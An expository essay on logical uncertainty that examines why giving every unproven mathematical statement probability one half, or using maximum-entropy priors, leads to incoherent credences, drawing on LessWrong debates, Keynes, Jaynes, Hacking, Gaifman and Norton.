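# Giving every unproven statement probability one half: maximum-entropy priors in logical uncertainty and why they fail

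## What does it mean to be unsure of a statement that a proof could settle?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity is already determined by known axioms or a known computation, but which the reasoner has not worked out. Someone asked whether 7,387 is prime usually cannot answer at once, though ordinary multiplication is enough to settle it (7,387 is 83 × 89). The topic belongs to the theory of rational belief, and its practical question is how to bet without a proof.

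In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Manfred describes a robot that has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime and earns a cookie if it is correct. The robot can't calculate the answer that fast, but guessing gives it a better chance of a cookie than not answering. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, because no prime above 5 ends in 5 or an even digit. Manfred asks what kind of reasoning should lead the robot to treat these four digits as equally good guesses, and whether it even makes sense to be indifferent between the real answer and an impossible one if you can't tell which is which.

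Booker's *The Nth Prime Page* and *A006988*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences OEIS, both give the trillionth prime as 29,996,224,275,833, which ends in 3. Ten seconds seems more than enough time for modern software to find it. The program primecount can count all the primes up to 10^14, a range that includes this one, in 0.02 seconds on a 32-core machine. To find a particular prime, it estimates where the prime should lie, counts the primes up to that point, and then searches onward from there. The time limit is therefore an assumption about the robot's resources rather than a fact about the prime. Manfred (2014), in *Foundations of Probability*, gives a case beyond any machine by substituting a prime so far along the list that the sun would explode before the robot finished.

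Some vocabulary first. A statement is a sentence of mathematics that is either true or false, such as "the trillionth prime ends in 7". An axiom is a statement that the reasoner starts from without proof, for instance "0 is a number". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the last line is the statement proved. The full record of a correct prime search counts as a proof too, only a long and dull one. (Gödel showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic leave some statements with neither a proof nor a refutation. No question about the last digit of a particular prime is among them.)

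A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, interpreted as the price of a bet. If the robot has credence 1/4 in "the trillionth prime ends in 7", it would pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and it would sell the ticket at the same price. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti introduced this interpretation in the 1930s (*On rereading Savage*, 2021).

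### A coin under a cup

Once someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a cup, "it shows heads" is already true or false, but people who haven't seen the coin can still give odds on it. A statement about the trillionth prime is also already true or false, so this doesn't set it apart from the statement about the coin. The LessWrong post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* therefore has a point in treating uncertainty about logic as no more confusing than the everyday kind.

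The two cases still differ in what would settle them. Somebody has to lift the cup to settle the coin's outcome, because everything the bettor knows fits both heads and tails. The robot could work out the prime's last digit by thinking alone, because the definition of a prime and the rules of arithmetic fit only one answer. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the same point with the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten digits a credence of about 1/10, even though nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run, and nothing random determines them.

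The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who learns that the opponent can give checkmate by moving a bishop to a certain square. The player knew all along that the bishop could reach that square. Schwarz says the player had all the information but had not converted it into a form fit for acting on. For the same reason, it isn't quite right to describe the robot as short of information. Schwarz thinks the central problem is how agents store and retrieve what they know, and complains that discussions often ignore this. His complaint applies to the methods that follow, which take the robot's credences as given and evaluate them, with little about how the robot produces them.

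### The laws of probability and what they force

Write P(A) for the credence in a statement A, and P(B | A) for the credence in B on the supposition that A is true. Three laws do most of the work:

- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A).
- Addition: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), provided A and B cannot both be true.
- Product: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The usual defence of these laws is that breaking them costs money. Manfred imagines someone who thinks each side of a coin has a 55% chance of landing up. To that person, a bet that returns $0.98 on heads and $0.98 on tails is worth 0.55 × 0.98 + 0.55 × 0.98, or about $1.08. They will pay $1 for it and lose two cents however the coin lands. Credences are coherent when no set of bets at one's own prices loses for certain in this way. Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem, as given in *On rereading Savage*, is that credences are coherent if and only if they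 obey the laws of probability.

Manfred thinks the laws should also govern bets on arithmetic, because the robot has preferences that a clever bookmaker can exploit and its cookie depends on the answer. The statistician Leonard Savage had also derived probabilities from seven conditions on consistent choice, without mentioning bookmakers, and Manfred holds that those conditions fit a bet on a prime just as well. Wei Dai objected in a comment under the post that Savage's conditions need a detailed reading before anyone calls them common sense, that they fail in some known puzzles, and that it might be better to try several methods on logical uncertainty and see what works. The objection seems fair. The betting argument is good evidence that incoherent prices are a defect, but much weaker evidence that a reasoner short of time can avoid them.

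The trouble starts with consequences. Take a statement B that has a proof, and let A stand for the axioms which that proof uses, joined by "and". The reasoner is certain of the axioms, so P(A) = 1. Then:

1. A splits into "A and B" and "A and not B". The second is impossible, so it gets 0, and P(A and B) = P(A) = 1.
2. B splits into "A and B" and "not A and B", so by addition P(B) = 1 + P(not A and B).
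3. No credence is above 1, so P(B) = 1.

These lines hold however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. Line 1 needs only that B follows from A. Ordinary probability theory therefore requires every logical consequence of one's certainties to have probability 1 as well, a requirement called logical omniscience. From the start, the coherent robot gives probability 1 to "ends in 3" and 0 to the other nine digits. The bettor can still be unsure about the coin under the cup, since neither heads nor tails follows from anything the bettor is certain of.

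Yuan reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1 to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman, any coherent set of credences is then equivalent to a probability distribution over models, the mathematical structures in which those axioms hold. A provable statement is true in every model, so it gets probability 1. A coherent reasoner can be unsure only about which model is the true one, and so can doubt only statements that hold in some models and fail in others. Yuan's digit of π is the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner can't be unsure of it.

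Manfred puts it more bluntly, saying that to give some probability to a wrong answer is to give probability to 0 = 1. The axioms refute "the trillionth prime ends in 7" just as they refute 0 = 1, so by the laws the two must have the same credence, and a robot that gives 1/4 to the first must also give 1/4 to the second. A commenter called Kurros objected that this holds only if you know the answer is wrong, and that people give credence to false statements all the time before they find out. The objection is surely right as a description of sensible behaviour, but the three laws cannot accommodate it because they don't take into account what the reasoner has noticed.

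Starting with modest credences and updating them with Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, doesn't help either. The theorem requires the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that evaluating this probability already requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

If the robot sells a ticket on "ends in 3" for 25 cents, it loses 75 cents, and it would have lost them however the world had turned out. But only a bookmaker who has done the calculation can set out to win that bet, whereas the bookmaker who exploits the 55% coin needs to know only the two prices. This difference is a good reason to agree with Yuan that immunity to every sure loss is much too strong a requirement for a reasoner who is not omniscient.

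*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* keeps the product rule and loosens line 1 instead. The robot can use "A implies B" to go from P(A) to P(A and B) only if it has found the implication within its limit, which could be ten seconds or some number of deductive steps. Manfred concedes that such limits are ugly. They allow credences strictly between 0 and 1 but don't supply any by themselves, so the robot has a small pool of proved statements and no probabilities for the rest.

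### Savage's digit of π

Savage saw that the theory he helped found is too demanding here. He wrote that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

If the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the computer time costs $50, computing the digit and then betting loses $40, while a free guess, with credence 1/10 in each digit, wins $1 on average. Guessing is clearly the sensible choice, but the credences behind it break the laws of probability, because nine of the ten digits can be refuted and each still gets 1/10. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and stressed that the difficulty is entirely general, not special to π. A student halfway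 through a truth table, not yet certain of a formula that will turn out true in every row, is in the same position as the robot and is hardly irrational.

So we can ask two separate questions about the robot's credences. The first is whether they obey the laws, as far as the robot has worked out the consequences. The second is how accurate they are once somebody computes the digit. We need a quantity to measure each.

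### Measuring ignorance and scoring a guess

Entropy measures how undecided a set of credences is. For possibilities that exclude one another and between them cover every case, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and a possibility with probability 0 contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A single statement with credence p has two possibilities, true and false, so

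H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and highest, at 1 bit, when p is 1/2. With more than two possibilities, entropy is again highest when all of them are equally probable. For example, four equally likely last digits have an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy depends only on the credences, so a robot can have low entropy and be confidently wrong.

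A scoring rule brings in the truth. It sets a penalty for a stated credence once somebody knows the answer, and lower is better. Two are common:

- The squared error is (x − p)², where x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A robot that gave 1/4 to "the trillionth prime ends in 3" pays (1 − 1/4)² = 0.5625.
- The logarithmic loss is −log₂ of the credence that the reasoner gave to whatever turned out to be the case. The same robot pays −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

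Squared error and logarithmic loss differ most for credences near 0 or 1. If a reasoner gives credence 0 to a true statement, as if it had a refutation, its squared error is 1 but its logarithmic loss is infinite.

Under both rules, the robot expects the smallest penalty when it announces its real credence. Suppose that credence is q and the robot announces p. It then expects a squared error of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression in p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. The expected logarithmic loss is also smallest at p = q, where it equals the entropy H. Entropy is therefore the logarithmic loss that a reasoner expects if its credences are right.

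The one-half rule gives probability 1 to every statement the reasoner has proved, 0 to every statement it has refuted, and 1/2 to everything else. The maximum-entropy prior starts from a chosen list of basic statements, whose internal structure it ignores. It gives equal probability to every way of marking them true or false that the proofs found so far allow. People confuse the two because, with nothing proved, both give 1/2 to each basic statement. But for two basic statements A and B, the one-half rule then gives "A and B" probability 1/2, while the maximum-entropy prior gives it 1/4.

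## Why does one half look like the right place to start?

In a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer Zed has a character called Bayesian Bob claim that any statement has a 50% probability of being true until evidence changes it. Some commenters called this plain wrong and others called it completely correct. Four separate arguments lead to one half. One appeals to the symmetry between a statement and its negation, another to a demand not to invent information, a third to a count of truths and falsehoods, and the fourth to the wish for a safe score.

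### Nothing favours either side

Take a statement S that the robot has not worked out.

1. The robot knows nothing that favours S over "not S", or "not S" over S.
2. If nothing favours one alternative over another, both get the same credence.
3. Exactly one of S and "not S" is true, so their credences add up to 1.
4. Therefore P(S) = 1/2.

The idea in line 2 is old. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all "equally possible" cases, by which he meant cases we are equally uncertain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that this is close to circular, because it's hard to say what being equally uncertain means except giving equal probabilities. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes restated the idea as a rule that alternatives have equal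 probability when we know of no reason to pick one over another. He named this the principle of indifference, though he was critical of it. The philosopher Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, regards it as almost a platitude, because beliefs need reasons and so shouldn't differ when the reasons for them are the same.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes derived the principle of indifference from a consistency rule that equivalent information should lead to equal probabilities. Suppose two reasoners know exactly the same things, and one must give a probability for S and the other for "not S". If swapping S and "not S" leaves everything they know unchanged, they face the same problem and must give the same number p. The probabilities of S and "not S" add up to 1, so p = 1 − p, and p is 1/2. The same swap works for any pair in a longer list, so n alternatives that differ only in their labels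 get 1/n each.

Line 1 of this derivation is a strong assumption. Let S be "the 10^100th digit of π is even". Five digits are even and five are odd, and most people know nothing that separates the two groups here, so one half is the right answer. Now let S be "the 10^100th digit of π is 7". Anyone who knows there are ten digits knows that S covers one of them and "not S" covers nine, so the two can no longer be swapped without changing the problem. Jaynes's rule, applied to the ten digits instead, gives 1/10. Symmetry therefore supports one half only when the reasoner knows nothing relevant that distinguishes the statement from its negation.

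Such differences are easy to miss, and Norton thinks Jaynes missed one. Jaynes imagined two experimenters who measure the same unknown time constant in different units, and he held that they were in the same state of knowledge. But if one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the number in minutes will be a sixtieth of the number in seconds.

Keynes had warned that his principle could produce contradictions. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* retells his simplest case, in which we wonder whether the cover of a book we haven't seen is red. We have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and to blue, so the probabilities of three mutually exclusive colours add up to 3/2.

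Norton would keep the principle and give up the assumption that probabilities can represent complete ignorance. He holds that an ignorant person has the same non-numerical degree of belief in every outcome and every grouping of outcomes. This removes the contradiction but doesn't help the robot much, because the robot has to name a price for a ticket. The critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who would answer with the whole range from 0 to 1 have the same difficulty, because the range doesn't settle whether 30 cents is cheap. Norton also assumes that the ignorant person knows all the logical connections among the statements, but the robot doesn't know them.

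### Not inventing information

Jaynes championed the principle of maximum entropy, which generalises the principle of indifference. It rests on two premises: credences should express only what the reasoner knows, and entropy measures how little a set of credences expresses. The reasoner should therefore choose the highest-entropy credences that fit what it knows. If it knows only that S is either true or false, it should give S a probability of 1/2. A probability of 0.9 would have about half a bit less entropy, so it would express information the reasoner doesn't have.

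According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics accuse this kind of reasoning of extracting information from ignorance. Defenders reply that it only lays down how to manage ignorance, since any unequal assignment would amount to claiming some knowledge. The digit of π is a good test for this reply. If we list two possibilities, "7" and "not 7", entropy is highest when each gets 1/2. If we list the ten digits, it's highest when each gets 1/10, and the total is 3.32 bits. Now suppose the robot insists on 1/2 for the digit 7 and shares the rest equally among the other nine, giving them 1/18 each. The entropy over the ten digits is then

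1/2 × log₂ 2 + 9 × 1/18 × log₂ 18 ≈ 2.58 bits.

So the supposedly neutral answer adds about 0.74 bits of unjustified information about which digit it is. Terrence Fine made the general objection in 1973 that anyone truly ignorant about some alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, but the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these it is applied to. *Bead jar guesses*, a LessWrong discussion of how likely a red bead is to come out of a jar you know nothing about, runs into the same difficulty. One participant would start with no preference among the mechanisms that might be producing the beads, but admits that this leaves open how to divide up the possibilities.

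This argument supports the maximum-entropy prior better than it supports the one-half rule. A reasoner with a sensible list of possibilities has good reason not to favour any of them without evidence. But "true" and "false" are often not the most detailed list available, and the argument doesn't determine which list to use.

### Counting truths and falsehoods

Under Zed's post, several people argued from a count instead.

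1. Every statement has a negation.
2. Exactly one member of each such pair is true.
3. In a finite collection made up of such pairs, half the statements are therefore true.
4. A statement drawn at random from the collection has a probability of 1/2 of being true.

One commenter objected that "not" makes a statement longer, so the pairs might not balance among statements of the same length. Anyone can add "and I like pudding" to any statement, but that doesn't mean half of all statements are about liking pudding. Someone replied that S is also the negation of "not S", so neither has to be longer. For any notation that makes truths shorter to write, a mirror-image notation makes falsehoods shorter. Another commenter, who had guessed that most statements of a given length were false, withdrew the guess.

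The count seems fine, but people don't draw their questions from balanced collections. They ask whether a number is prime, or whether a digit is 7, and seldom ask about the negations. One participant noted that it's hard to guess a truth like "Obama is the 44th president" by luck, but very easy to list a million things that don't orbit Pluto. The balance holds only if negative statements like these count as much as positive ones.

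Even if half the statements in a collection are true, one half is a reasonable probability only for someone who hasn't read the statement. Take 1,000 far-off digits of π and write down, for each, "this digit is 7" and "this digit is not 7". Exactly half of the 2,000 statements are true. But if about a tenth of the digits are sevens, then about 10% of the statements without "not" are true and about 90% of those with it are, so a reader who notices the word "not" should assign a probability far from one half.

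The participants tried to defend the argument by sealing statements in envelopes so that nobody could read them. One of them replied that giving a sealed statement probability 0.5 only expresses an opinion about whether the person who filled the envelope chose a true statement. This seems right, because the counting argument needs an assumption about how somebody selected the statement, and once the envelope is open, the text matters too.

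### The safest number

The argument from safety doesn't rely on symmetry. The robot can't tell whether S is true, so it chooses the credence that makes its worst possible penalty as small as possible. A credence below 1/2 has a squared error above 0.25 if S is true, and a credence above 1/2 has one if S is false. At exactly 1/2 the error is 0.25 either way. Logarithmic loss also favors 1/2, where the loss is always 1 bit, while any other credence could lead to a larger loss. For example, a credence of 0.6 in a false statement has a squared error of 0.36 and a logarithmic loss of 1.32 bits.

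All of this is correct, and no other credence has this guarantee. But a credence with a low worst case can still be inaccurate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 digits of π are sevens, and two robots give credences to each statement of the form "this digit is 7".

| Credence in every statement | Worst squared error | Average squared error | Worst log loss | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
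| 1/10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |

The robot that assigns 1/10 does much worse on the 100 true statements but far better overall. On squared error, it would do worse overall only if more than 30% of the digits were sevens. The robot that assigns 1/2 would get a squared error of 0.25 on any list of statements, so its score doesn't depend on knowing anything about π.

Preparing for the worst case makes sense against an opponent who can decide whether a statement is true after hearing the robot's answer, but no one can change a digit of π. An opponent might still ask only about digits that are sevens, and then one half is the better answer. Even then, answering one half protects only the robot's score, because a bookmaker who has computed the digits can still win 50 cents from the robot on every ticket.

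The guarantee also depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "is this digit a 7?", the robot minimizes its worst-case log loss by answering 1/2, but if the question is "which digit is this?", it does so by giving each of the ten digits 1/10. The robot has the same information in both cases, so minimizing worst-case loss isn't enough to determine what probability it should give to 7.

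### Before any information

The commenter komponisto gave the best defence of Bob's claim, which was to measure credence by the logarithm of the odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)). Evidence adds up on this scale. A clue that is eight times as likely if S is true as if S is false adds 3 bits, whatever the score was before. One half has odds of 1 to 1 and a score of 0 bits, so it is the credence of a reasoner who has no evidence yet. Komponisto meant no evidence at all, including about how many possibilities there are or how complex the statement is.

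Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, disagreed. He wrote that once you have the faintest idea what would make a statement true, you can count its symbols and start a rough prior probability from that count instead of from 50%. If you have no such idea, he argued, there is nothing to give a probability to. His example was the string "understand up without any clams", for which nobody can say what would make it true. He challenged komponisto to explain why an AI that gives probabilities to labels it knows nothing about would work better than one that doesn't. Komponisto answered that the program might well print a syntax error, but that the 50% was a step inside the calculation, where the program's count of information has to start at some number before the first digit of the statement arrives.

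One of Zed's first critics came to agree partly with komponisto. You can compute 3⁴ by starting from 1 and multiplying by 3 four times. Starting from 1 doesn't change the result, and a computer would waste effort on the extra multiplication, but 1 is what you have left when you remove all the threes.

Another commenter objected with an example. Suppose you know only that n is an integer, and you assign probability 1/2 to each of three statements: n is odd, n is positive, and n is greater than 3. The last two assignments imply that n has zero probability of being 1, 2 or 3, and the same reasoning with larger numbers gives every other positive integer probability zero. The commenter concluded that these probabilities are undefined without a prior distribution for n.

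Spreading probability evenly over the integers doesn't work either. If each one gets the same positive probability, enough of them together exceed 1, and if each gets 0, the usual rule for infinite sums makes the total 0. The best one can do is a nearly flat distribution. ThatsMaths' *Think of a Number* (2020) plots some for the positive integers, in which the probability of n is proportional to 1/n^s with s slightly above 1. For s = 1.1, "n is odd" has a probability of about 0.53, but "n is greater than 3" has about 0.83. As s approaches 1, the second tends to 1. The first tends to 1/2 because odd and even numbers alternate, which is something we know about integers.

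Komponisto replied that every probability does need a prior distribution, but that the claim was only that a prior giving a hypothesis anything other than 50% doesn't represent total ignorance of that hypothesis. Komponisto also granted that we almost never reach total ignorance in practice. One participant called it impossible, because anyone who knows that something is a hypothesis already knows something about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also expresses doubt that cases without any evidence arise outside artificial examples.

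After these concessions, little of Bob's claim applies to the robot. Komponisto is right that one half is the natural zero of the scale, but Yudkowsky's point holds for any statement that a reasoner can read. The robot understands "the trillionth prime ends in 7", and that understanding should already have moved its probability away from one half. The one-half rule keeps it there until there is a proof or refutation. The rule also can't hold for every statement as written, because, as another commenter pointed out, P, "P and Q" and "P and not Q" can't all have probability 1/2.

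## Can every unproven statement have probability one half at once?

Two unrelated open questions are enough to show that it can't. Let A be "the 10^100th digit of π is even" and let B be "the next digit of π is even". Nobody has proved or refuted A, "A and B" or "A and not B", so the one-half rule gives all three a probability of 1/2. But:

1. "A and B" and "A and not B" can't both be true, and A is true exactly when one of them is.
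2. By the addition law, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.
3. The rule requires P(A) = 1/2.

A bookmaker can profit from this contradiction. She buys a ticket on A from the robot for 50 cents and sells it tickets on "A and B" and "A and not B" for 50 cents each, which leaves the robot 50 cents down. If A is true, the robot collects a dollar on one of its two tickets and owes a dollar on the ticket it sold. If A is false, no ticket pays, so the robot loses 50 cents either way.

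The bookmaker needs to know only three prices and the meaning of "and" to do this, not any digits of π. The robot could find this mistake in well under ten seconds, so a shortage of computing time doesn't excuse the one-half rule.

Keynes's book with the unseen cover has the same fault, since three 50-cent tickets, on red, black and blue, cost $1.50 in total and return at most a dollar. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes avoided the contradiction by restricting his principle of indifference. It doesn't apply if one of the alternatives can be split into others of the same kind as its rival. "Not red" can be split into black, blue and other colours, so red and not-red don't get 1/2 each. Keynes also imagined a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, with no evidence about which. If we count three countries, France gets a probability of 1/3, but if we group the other two as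 the British Isles, it gets 1/2. The restriction keeps 1/3, because the British Isles can be split.

This works well for digits, where the list of ten is an obvious place to stop, but it doesn't always work. Norton takes an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises, a glass in which the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over that range, "more water than wine" gets 2/3, because the stretch from 1 to 2 is twice as long as the stretch from 1/2 to 1. The ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over it gives 2/3 to "more wine than water". The two descriptions are mirror images, so there is no reason to prefer either, and neither range has a smallest division at which to stop.

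### Ten tickets on one digit

The loss grows with the number of alternatives. Nobody has computed the number of primes below 10^100, and as far as anyone knows, its last digit could be any of the ten. The one-half rule therefore gives probability 1/2 to each of the ten statements "the last digit is d". The robot will pay 50 cents for each of the ten tickets, $5 in all. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the robot loses $4.

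If exactly one of n alternatives is true, a robot that follows the rule loses n/2 − 1 dollars. The loss is zero for n = 2, the only case in which the rule is coherent. The trillionth prime has four possible last digits, so the robot pays $2 to bet on all of them and gets back $1. A robot that gives each digit probability 1/4 pays $1 and gets back $1.

### Which statements can share one half

Many statements can have probability 1/2 at once. Suppose A and B have no logical connection, so there are four possible cases: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. If each case gets 1/4, then A and B each get 1/2, and so do their negations. "Exactly one of A and B" also gets 1/2, since it covers two of the four cases, and so does "both or neither". Norton counts 16 logically different statements that can be built from A and B. With these probabilities, six of them get 1/2, four get 1/4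 and four get 3/4. The other two are the statement that is always true and the one that is always false.

Giving A and B probability 1/2 each doesn't determine the probability of "A and B". *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) gives the general limits, which Maurice Fréchet worked out in 1935. If P(A) = x and P(B) = y, then P(A and B) must lie between x + y − 1 (or 0, if that is larger) and the smaller of x and y. P(A or B) must lie between the larger of x and y and x + y (or 1, if that is smaller). When x and y are both 1/2, P(A and B) can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and P(A or B) anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

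So A, B and "A and B" could all have 1/2 without contradiction. But then "A and not B" and "B and not A" would both have 0, and the robot would be certain that the two digits of π are both even or both odd. That's a strange thing to be certain of when you know nothing about either digit. If "exactly one of A and B" must have 1/2 as well, there is only one possibility left:

P(exactly one) = P(A) + P(B) − 2 × P(A and B)

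1/2 = 1 − 2 × P(A and B)

P(A and B) = 1/4

The probabilities of the other compounds follow from this. "A or B" gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which has probability 1/4, so it also gets 3/4.

| Statement | One-half rule | Value forced by 1/2 for A, B and "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A or B | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| If A then B | 1/2 | 3/4 |

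The maximum-entropy prior gives the same values when A and B are its basic statements, because it weights the four cases equally. The gap between such values and one half widens with more statements. With ten unconnected statements and equal weights on all 1,024 cases, "all ten are true" has probability 1/1,024 and "at least one is true" has probability 1,023/1,024, but the one-half rule gives 1/2 to both.

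Hosni and Landes show that no formula can compute the credence in "A and B" from the credences in A and in B alone, so a different formula cannot rescue the rule. Suppose A and "not A" both have credence 1/2. The formula would have to give "A and A" the same value as "A and not A", because the inputs are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases. But "A and A" is equivalent to A, so it needs 1/2, and "A and not A" is impossible, so it needs 0. Any method of assigning credences must therefore account for how the statements are related, not only for their individual credences.

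Three mutually exclusive statements cannot all have probability 1/2, because their probabilities would add up to 3/2. If B follows from A, both can have probability 1/2 only if "B and not A" has probability 0.

Arithmetic statements with no logical connection to each other are hard to find. The definition of π determines both digits, and the robot can treat A and B as unconnected only because it hasn't found the calculation that shows whether they're true.

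### Implications the reasoner hasn't found

One defense of incoherent credences is that a reasoner can't be blamed for missing an implication it had no time to find. Manfred and a commenter argued about whether such a reasoner breaks the product rule in the comments on another of his posts, about how classical logic fits inside probability.

Manfred's example was a robot that knows it is raining and knows that rain makes the grass wet, so P(rain) = 1 and P(wet | rain) = 1. It runs out of time before putting these together and settles for P(wet) = 0.5. Manfred said this breaks the product rule, because

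P(wet) ≥ P(wet and rain) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 1.

The commenter answered that a robot that hasn't worked out the connection has no right to P(wet | rain) = 1 in the first place. It should treat "if it rains, the grass is wet" as one more uncertain statement and give that 1/2 too. Given rain, the grass is certainly wet if the conditional is true and certainly dry if it is false, so

P(wet | rain) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

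The robot follows the product rule throughout. When it later finds a proof of the conditional, it updates on the proof as it would on any other evidence, and P(wet) rises to 1.

Manfred replied that this was a different problem. P(wet | rain) = 1 already means that rain without wet grass is impossible, so the commenter had removed one of the robot's axioms, and the remaining ones no longer determined the answer. Another participant compared the commenter's move to a Lewis Carroll paradox in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until someone adds a premise saying that it follows, and then asks for another premise about that one. The argument died down when Manfred's side explained that the post was about a robot with unlimited resources.

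The commenter's arithmetic is correct. The numbers fit a probability distribution over two cases, rain with wet grass and rain with dry grass. In mathematics, though, the uncertain conditional may itself be provable, so the commenter gives up the requirement that every logical truth have probability 1. That seems reasonable for a reasoner with a time limit. The approach also lets the robot compare the computation needed to find a proof with the value of the answer, and allow for errors in a very long proof, which the commenter suggested might come from cosmic rays flipping bits in its memory.

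But the one-half rule still fails. The commenter noticed partway through that the credences in rain and in the conditional already determined P(wet), and that 0.5 was right by luck. The one-half rule doesn't account for such constraints, even when they are obvious.

In 1967 Hacking proposed changing what counts as a sure loss. On the usual definition, a set of bets is a sure loss if it loses in every logically possible case. Hacking instead counted the cases that the bettor hasn't yet ruled out. A person may know one statement, know that it implies a second, and still not know the second because they have never put the two together. On this view the robot can give 1/10 to each last digit of the number of primes below 10^100. Nine of the ten cases are impossible, but the robot can't tell which nine, so bets that lose in the tenth case don't necessarily lose in every case it hasn't ruled out.

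This is the right verdict on 1/10. The ten tickets at 50 cents each are still a sure loss, because the robot knows that a number has only one last digit, so it loses $4 in every case it considers possible. Hacking's standard would excuse the one-half rule only in someone who hadn't noticed even that fact. The standard's main weakness is that it would excuse such a person completely. Someone who fails to see that "A and B" implies A may charge more for a ticket on "A and B" than for one on A, and by Hacking's standard has done nothing wrong.

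The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a stricter version in 2004. Credences apply to a limited collection of statements and must agree with the implications that a limited amount of deduction can establish. Suppose the collection contains the ten statements about the last digit, and the limit allows a few short steps. Then the robot must make the ten credences add up to 1, but it doesn't have to know the result of a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe. Unlike Hacking, Gaifman can count a missed implication within the limit as a mistake even if the robot didn't notice it.

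It's harder to say where the limit should be, but it has to apply to the total number of steps. If we required only that anyone certain of the premises be certain of whatever follows from them in one easy step, certainty would still pass through all 1,000 lines of a 1,000-line proof, because a long proof consists entirely of such steps. The reasoner would again have to be logically omniscient. With a limit on total steps, a robot that stops at line 500 may be certain of that line and give probability 1/2 to line 501, even though line 501 follows immediately. This is odd, but it is unavoidable for any reasoner who stops somewhere.

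### A degree of belief that isn't a number

Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value. Norton writes I for the non-numerical belief of a completely ignorant person. He gives two arguments that such a person must assign the same I to every contingent statement, meaning one that logic alone neither proves nor refutes.

His first argument uses the same merging of alternatives that caused trouble in the case of the man from France. Suppose an ignorant person has the same belief I in each of several alternatives, and the last two are then merged. If the person is as ignorant about the shorter list as about the longer one, they must also believe equally in each item on the shorter list. The first alternative is unchanged, so belief in it is still I, and belief in the merged pair must therefore be I too. Repeating the merging gives belief I in every group that leaves out at least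 one alternative.

Norton's second argument is a story about codes. A message is about to arrive concerning two outcomes, "land" and "sea", and a code book numbers all 16 messages that can be built from them. In book A, number 6 means "sea". In book B, every number stands for the negation of what it means in book A, so 6 means "not sea". You expect book A, then find out that the sender is using book B. If you're completely ignorant, this shouldn't affect your belief in message 6, so "sea" and "not sea" must have the same degree of belief. The same goes for every other contingent message and its negation. Norton then adds that a statement can't have less support than something that implies it, which makes the support for all 14 contingent messages equal. Norton's *Disbelief as the Dual of Belief* describes the same state as the only one of its kind that stays the same for contingent statements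 when truth and falsity change places.

Norton's ignorance state, like the one-half rule, gives every undecided statement the same value, whatever its relation to the others. But his value, I, is not additive, so two I's don't sum to certainty as two halves do. This explains what went wrong with 1/2, and it suggests that those who defend the rule as an expression of ignorance have described ignorance correctly but chosen the wrong mathematics for it.

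This solution has a serious drawback. Suppose we offer the robot a choice between two free tickets, one that pays out if the last digit is 7 and one that pays out if it is not 7. The second is obviously better, but both statements have degree I, so the robot's beliefs give it no reason to prefer either ticket.

Norton's state may also not cover the robot, because it is limited to contingent statements. Arithmetic either proves or refutes "The number of primes below 10^100 ends in 7", so that statement isn't contingent. Norton mentions a more extensive ignorance that includes logical truths, and he sees no contradiction in it. He considers it less interesting because a person can in principle learn logical truths without outside evidence. The robot can too, but not in ten seconds. The extended state is also too broad, since it leaves the robot unsure of "A or not A".

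### Intervals

Others keep numbers but represent the robot's opinion about a statement by a set of probabilities, usually an interval. Each member of the set comes from a coherent assignment to all the statements. The bottom of the interval is the most the robot would pay for a ticket, and the top is the least it would accept for selling one. Hosni and Landes point out that sets of probabilities may be the more suitable measure when the available information doesn't determine a single one. If the robot knows only that A and B each have probability 1/2, its interval for "A and B" runs from 0 to 1/2.

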